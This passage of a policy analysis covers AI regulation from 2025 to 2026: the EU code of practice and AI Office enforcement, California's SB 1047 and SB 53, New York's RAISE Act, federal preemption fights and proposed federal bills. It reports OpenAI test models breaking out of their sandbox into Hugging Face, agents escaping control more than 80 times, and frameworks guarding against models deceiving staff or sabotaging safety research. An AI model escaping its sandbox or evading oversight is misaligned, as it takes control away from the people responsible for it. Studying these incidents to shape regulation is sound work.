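The Commission could have proceeded without the companies, because it can give the code "general validity," which would make it the official way to assess compliance whether or not anyone signs. Nemitz and Oueslati thought officials were making too little use of this power. Some officials had come to measure the code's success by whether large US companies signed it, which let companies get a weaker text by threatening not to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without their signatures.

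The US government added to the pressure when its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, months after Vice President JD Vance spoke against heavy regulation at the Paris summit. The bargaining continued despite the legal duty because the Commission wanted cooperation as well as compliance.

The European Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology, told providers it was "aligned with their needs," according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Most large Western developers signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. So did Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. By April 2026 the Commission listed 28 full signatories, which did not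 include Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It must therefore show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. This is an odd result for anyone who expects a company to object most to safety rules, but it fits the drafting history. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright."

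Meta made its opposition to the code clear in February 2025, months before the text was final, and confirmed in July that it would not sign at all. Nemitz and Oueslati saw such refusals partly as a signal of support for the US government.

Meta faces no fine for refusing to sign the code, but it gives up the easier route to compliance. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the code may face more requests for information. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, so a non-signatory could be fined more for the same violation. Nemitz and Oueslati add that, after an accident, US courts might treat a refusal to sign as evidence of carelessness.

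All this is still rather theoretical. OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly face the first formal investigations, both signed the code. Meta, which did not sign it, also disclosed an incident during testing in 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

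The AI Office can now demand information and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A regulation that took effect on August 10, 2026, sets out how companies must give evaluators access; Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the text. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk or to withdraw or recall a model, and it can restrict a model's availability in the EU. US agencies have no clear equivalent to these powers.

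Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with revenue below €500 million. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so 3% would have been about $10.5 billion. The maximum fine for breaking Biden's reporting rule was tiny by comparison.

The AI Office may have trouble using all these powers. Forty of its 140 staff worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question about the office's capacity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent scientists also advises the office.

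On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. It now expected providers to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because officials had already been in close dialogue with them.

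The summer's hacking incidents led the AI Office to use its new powers for the first time, on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given the office documents, but it found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Under the White House accord, officials who found a company's answers insufficient could only ask again.

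Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were "currently assessing the replies" to their requests (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies have a potentially strong defense because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, argues that this leaves a structural gap, because the legislators were thinking of finished products. OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face. If they were not yet general-purpose models in the legal sense,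 the duties to assess risks and report incidents might not have applied to them.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code's third draft gives this view some support, because it had signatories begin assessing and reducing risks while a model was still in development. Commission guidelines also treat development as part of a model's life cycle. The argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because one it keeps for its own use might never come under the Act, however dangerous it is.

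OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in that case but might not in future ones.

The voluntary American accord has the wider scope here, since its controls apply during training, while the Act's penalties may not apply until a model is on the market. If a company challenged a fine, the EU's courts would make the final ruling on the exemption. Until then the Commission's lawyers have to be careful, because losing the first case would show every developer the limits of the Act.

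### Delays to other parts of the Act

Companies kept lobbying after the Act passed. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million trying to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations. Legislators then amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules on high-risk uses before they took effect. Most of these rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

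Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl blame extensive lobbying for the wider package of changes to digital laws, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. The Commission's explanation was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Both could be true, since a missing standard gives lobbyists a good argument for delay. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

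The dates for the general-purpose model duties did not change. Businesses asked for a delay to the Act in July 2025, and the Commission refused at the time. The code probably helped, because providers of these models could not complain that they lacked guidance on how to comply. Binding law can weaken after adoption, but the European Parliament and the member states had to agree on an amending law to postpone the high-risk rules, whereas the advertisers abandoned Do Not Track with a letter.

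## State laws in California and New York, and the effort to override them

A state legislature can regulate AI companies without their consent, as the EU did, and in 2025 California and New York both passed laws on frontier models. Each bill also needed the governor's signature. California's legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but they have not done so in more than 40 years. Companies therefore only had to persuade the governor, who was a pivotal party in Underdal's sense.

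### The California bill that Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers, before training began, to be able to shut a model down promptly and to write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A court could have decided what was unreasonable, whereas the Seoul pledge lets each company set its own limit on risk.

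The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), as did Google and Meta. Anthropic disliked an early version. Legislators then amended the bill, partly to limit the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred, and Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

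Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

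Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group favored making companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, citing the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. The group also supported independent evaluation and a system in which developers must report incidents and users may do so. It warned against relying on a single threshold, and wanted officials to be able to replace a measure such as computing power if it stopped working.

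### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to stop training and every copy they control | None |
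| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit beyond the company's own framework |
| Audits | A yearly outside audit from 2026 | None; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
| Liability before harm | The attorney general can sue over an imminent threat to public safety | Penalties for breaking disclosure duties or the company's own framework |
| Safety framework | Published with redactions; must meet a duty of reasonable care | Published with redactions; the company sets its own thresholds |
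| Incident reports | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| Whistleblowers | Covers employees of developers and their contractors | Covers employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

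For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation falls from $100 million to $1 million.

SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A court can decide whether a company published the required documents, told the truth, reported incidents and followed its own framework. But the company can loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law is much like the Seoul pledge enforced with fines, except that it does not require companies to promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, as the pledge does.

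Still, the law has some advantages over a pledge. A company can be fined for ignoring its framework even if nobody gets hurt. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, without requiring proof that customers relied on them. That makes it a better fit for AI safety claims than the consumer protection law that might apply to the September accord.

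Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 does not fully explain why he signed SB 53. His main complaint about SB 1047 was that it left out small models, and SB 53 leaves them out too. He had also called adaptability critical, but SB 53 is harder to update. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing threshold by regulation, while SB 53 only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. SB 53 does address his complaint about basic uses, since it puts few limits on what a large model may do. It was also much easier for companies to accept.

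### How companies shaped SB 53

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, provides unusually direct evidence of industry influence. It lists changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." Legislators removed the independent audits, which would have started in 2030, although the expert group had supported outside evaluation. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and required companies to report several kinds of incident only when they cause actual harm. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and the state must keep the summaries it receives confidential.

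At least one definition became stricter. In July 2025, the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths to 50 and counts serious injuries toward it as well.

Anthropic supported SB 53, along with labor and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators made further changes, though the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they signed the European code of practice or a safety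 agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a narrower version of this idea that lets a company meet the state's incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved.

The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Companies had weakened the bill substantially but could not stop it, and it could become law without their trade groups' agreement. In the facial recognition talks, by contrast, the trade associations could block any rule on consent by refusing to agree. Wiener told KQED, in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that he had worked with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill "that he would sign." The need for Newsom's signature explains much of the weakening without any improper influence on Wiener, but it does not explain why Newsom wanted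 a weaker bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It required companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

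Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. New York governors can negotiate changes to a passed bill because they could otherwise veto it. Hochul wanted to replace much of the text with language from SB 53. The agreed version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

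| Provision | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
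| Oversight | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new state office |

In both states, the governor's veto power was enough to remove the limit on dangerous releases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider shift in state bills after SB 1047 from liability to transparency. New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so nobody has tested it in court.

### Enforcement in 2026

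SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The framework required extra safeguards for such models to prevent behavior such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place.

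OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

The dispute points to a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves. Violations of a vague framework are harder to prove, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less and to be vague. SB 53 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might protect what OpenAI said about complying but would not excuse a failure to comply. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December.

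A bigger gap in the law appeared in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. They must also report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, unless this happens during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the state might have argued that this exception did not apply, but it would still have had to show that the deception increased the risk.

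SB 1047 might well have covered the breach. It counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as an incident, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Legislators had narrowed SB 53's reporting duty to meet industry objections, and the narrower duty did not cover the breach, one of the most serious AI incidents to date, which came ten months after Newsom signed the law. OpenAI did report the breach to European regulators.

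Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The claims on the cover of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rely on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which both predate AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

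Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reported that an OpenAI spokesperson complained of unequal treatment, saying all the leading labs had found the same problem. That may be true, but it is a weak defense if the other companies' tests were also unsafe. Like the Rite Aid case, the suit supports Dickinson's argument for relying on general law. But a nuisance case usually begins after something has gone wrong, so a court must decide afterwards what precautions OpenAI should have taken.

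Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that a coalition of advocacy groups sued five AI companies on November 12 to halt further development. Because the coalition cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, its case needs some other legal basis. xAI sued Attorney General Bonta in December 2025 over a separate California law that makes companies disclose their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

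### The moratorium vote

While states were writing these laws, companies and their allies in Washington tried to override them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years, and the bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them.

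Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if their provisions directly affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, briefly agreed to a five-year version with exceptions, then proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1.

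The opposition was less united than the vote suggests. Once the deal with Blackburn collapsed, supporters of the moratorium had little reason to defend it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. But they had failed to assemble a majority, partly because some Republican senators and governors wanted to protect their own states' laws. House Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to pass preemption, as part of the annual defense bill, but had to leave it out.

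### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, soon after the attempt to override state laws through the defense bill failed. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, for much the same reason that Truman could not seize the steel mills, so he directed federal agencies to use their existing powers.

The order instructed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider putting similar conditions on other grants. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when state laws requiring changes to truthful AI output would conflict with the federal ban on deception. The order also called for proposed legislation to override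 state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

The order put no duties on AI companies. It came closest by instructing the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard, which would also replace conflicting state rules. Six months later, the same administration only made requests of developers, but it was willing to threaten states with lawsuits and loss of funding for requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

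A lack of legal power cannot explain this difference, because the president's power over the states was doubtful too. Congress controls federal spending, and agencies generally need its authorization to attach new conditions to grants. The lawsuits also face a difficult precedent from 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A company that sells AI in California might have trouble showing that SB 53 interferes with interstate trade more than the pig law did. A First Amendment claim that SB 53 forces companies to speak may be stronger, but courts often allow governments to require factual disclosures.

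The threat could work even without a victory in court, because a state that depends on federal broadband money may drop a bill rather than risk losing the money. Illinois nevertheless enacted a similar law on frontier models in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). In August, KPMG still described challenges under the order as a possibility, and said it was unclear whether letting companies follow federal standards instead would protect the state laws.

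In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a national framework to override state AI laws the administration considered unduly burdensome. Some federal bills introduced since then contain preemption clauses, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December.

### The argument for one national rule

An AI model is the same product in every state, and a company cannot easily build 50 versions of it. Even small differences between laws can be expensive if each state has its own definitions, deadlines and forms. Federal officials also have access to classified information about hacking and biological weapons that state officials mostly lack. And if California in effect sets the rules for the whole country, people in other states live under a policy they could not vote on. California accepted part of this argument for uniform rules in SB 53, which bars its cities and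 counties from regulating the same risks.

The argument for overriding state laws is stronger for AI laws in general than for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. States have passed many rules on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, and a small company could struggle to track them all. But the main duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford lawyers. The two laws are also very similar. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, which would give the country something like a single rule without action by Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to the state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation,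 calls mandated transparency "the right starting point."

Critics of preemption mostly object to removing state law before there is a federal law to replace it. Under the House moratorium, companies could have stopped publishing their frameworks or ignored the ones they had published, risking little beyond bad publicity and lawsuits under general law. A federal statute that imposed its own duties on companies would avoid this gap, and could be stricter than SB 53. But a weak federal standard that prevented states from going further could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

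Preemption would also weaken voluntary agreements, because the threat of legislation comes mostly from the states while Congress is stalled. If Ash, Birch and Cedar knew that no state could regulate them for ten years, and thought Congress was unlikely to act, they would have much less reason to agree to even six days of testing.

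## Binding federal rules proposed in 2026

A federal statute could require every frontier developer in the country to test its models, and could let the government stop a dangerous release. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several such laws, but Congress had passed none. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

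| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Reps. Obernolte and Trahan) | Publish a safety framework and pay for outside checks | Commerce Department and attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced in July; sponsor preparing a new text |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal) | Take part in government testing | Energy Department; at least $1 million per day | Introduced in September 2025; no vote |
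| Secure A.I. Development Act (Sen. Warner) | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights 21 days before release | At least $100,000 per day | Introduced in July; no vote |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Sen. Warner) | Give access to a model 45 days before release | A new AI Safety Board | Blocked on September 29 |
| Unpublished Senate draft (Sens. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes | Government could block a release; the company could sue | Talks stalled in September |
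| Shutdown bills (Sen. Kennedy; Reps. Lieu and Moran) | Build a way to shut the model down | Under the Lieu–Moran bill, Homeland Security could order a shutdown | No vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar) | Do not build superintelligent AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September; no vote |

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have the most detailed proposal. In June they released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered frontier models, cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill.

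The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as California's SB 53, 10^26 operations, and imposes more duties on larger companies. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on a new model by its release date. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. Once spending reaches $10 billion and revenue passes $5 billion, the company must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

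An auditor would check whether a company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily, as it could under the September accord. A verifier would have to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which California does not do.

The standard verifiers would apply is quite loose. A company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier who believed a model would probably help cure cancer could use this standard to justify a great deal of risk.

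Verifiers would report at least every six months to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not get an unwelcome report softened before officials saw it. The company would then have 30 days to publish a version with sensitive details removed. The bill does not directly require a company to follow its verifier's recommendations, although the department could write rules requiring corrective action. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

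The secretary could then suspend the model, including its training and its use inside the company. This power goes well beyond anything in the state laws. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

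For other violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million, as in California, but each day counts as a new violation. A company that went a year without publishing a framework could therefore owe $365 million.

Developers would also have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which California's reporting rule did not cover.

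Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Government testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the government to test advanced AI models itself. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already test nuclear weapons. According to a summary by Congress Docket, developers would have to take part and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced model without complying, and congress.wiki lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

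A minimum fine is unusual among these proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could set a small penalty for a company it sympathized with, but under this proposal the fine for a 30-day violation would be at least $30 million.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them, so a company that had handed over everything could apparently release its model even after a terrible result. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley said that the administration was already informally doing some of what the bill calls for and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it."

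Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill in July that would give the testing role to the NSA. Companies would have to register frontier models and give the agency their weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The text from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, with no computing threshold. This definition should stay useful longer than one based on the number of computing operations, but a developer may not know that its model is covered until after building it.

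The choice of agency affects what the public would learn. Trahan defended her bill for putting the work in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it," instead of in the national security agencies. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than the Commerce Department, but outsiders could not tell whether it was testing models carefully or leniently. Giving any agency the weights also creates another copy that a foreign government could steal.

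### How one senator blocked a bill

Warner's other proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board and require access to advanced models 45 days before release. On September 29, the day Trump and six companies signed their accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected, which was enough to block it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

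The Senate's ordinary way of passing a bill is slow. The majority leader has to bring it to the floor, and opponents can keep debating until 60 senators vote to stop them. To save time on routine business, a senator can instead ask to pass a bill immediately without a recorded vote, but a single objection ends the request.

An objection does not defeat the bill, so John Thune, the majority leader, could still have scheduled a vote the next week. Senators also make these requests expecting an objection, because it puts an opponent on record, and Warner may have been doing that.

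Cruz was working on a rival bill with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published that morning, he said he was frustrated by the delay and that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." Warner's bill would have overtaken those talks. There is also a decent procedural argument against passing such an important bill by unanimous consent, which skips the debate and amendments that might catch mistakes.

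Warner said he would keep pushing. Two weeks earlier he had been less hopeful about his colleagues, telling the Associated Press that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated the remark.

### The negotiated Senate draft

In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating as the one most likely to lead to action that year. The senators have not released a text, so the details come from aides and lobbyists. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged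 unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

A duty of care sets a goal and leaves the method to the company. A judge can apply it to dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law, much as SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would have worked in California. But companies cannot be sure beforehand what will count as reasonable. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be allowed to ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, which could help enforce the duty before an accident.

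The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and opposed a light-touch approach. Cruz canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, and by late September he and Klobuchar had agreed that the committee would not act before the election.

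A federal law can bind companies that refuse to agree to it, but many politicians have to agree to pass one, and even an agreement among the three would not have been enough. Solender (2026) pointed out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that his chamber would not act before the election either. The president can also veto a bill, and in September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

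### State law as the price of a federal rule

Supporters of federal rules have offered to override state laws to win over Republicans and companies. The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports.

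The word "new" makes it unclear whether the bill covers laws already in force, such as SB 53. But the bill also says that states may not "adopt or enforce" such requirements, so companies would certainly argue that it does. States could still apply general laws, protect children, and regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and could sue companies under the federal act. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

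Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders a letter about this bargain on September 16. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they asked that the government rather than the companies set binding standards, that independent evaluation be mandatory, and that states remain free to go further than Congress. They wrote that companies' transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

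The FRONTIER Act satisfies this letter fairly well on evaluation and partly on government standards. It clearly fails on state law, because the coalition wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed, and the act sets a maximum. If Congress later refused to update the act, states could do very little about new dangers.

### Shutdown mechanisms and a ban

In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a bill that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

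Companies can already switch off a model that runs on their own servers, and Anthropic did so within hours in June. A legal duty to be able to do this would mostly make them prove that the switch works and that someone is authorized to use it. It would do little about a model whose weights people have downloaded, because the developer does not control those copies. Someone also has to notice the problem in time, which is difficult when agents work faster than their supervisors can read.

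A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason. The magazine argues that the list of traits would cover systems already in use.

A ban has one practical advantage over a testing law, since officials would not have to decide how safe an AI system must be. But they would have to define superintelligence, and a narrow definition would let companies build systems that fall just short of it. In November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement may be easier to define, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so lawmakers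 would have to decide how much AI help to allow.

### What the companies have proposed

AI companies have themselves asked for some binding rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. In a June 2026 paper, OpenAI favored mandatory evaluation. In September, Amodei said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed.

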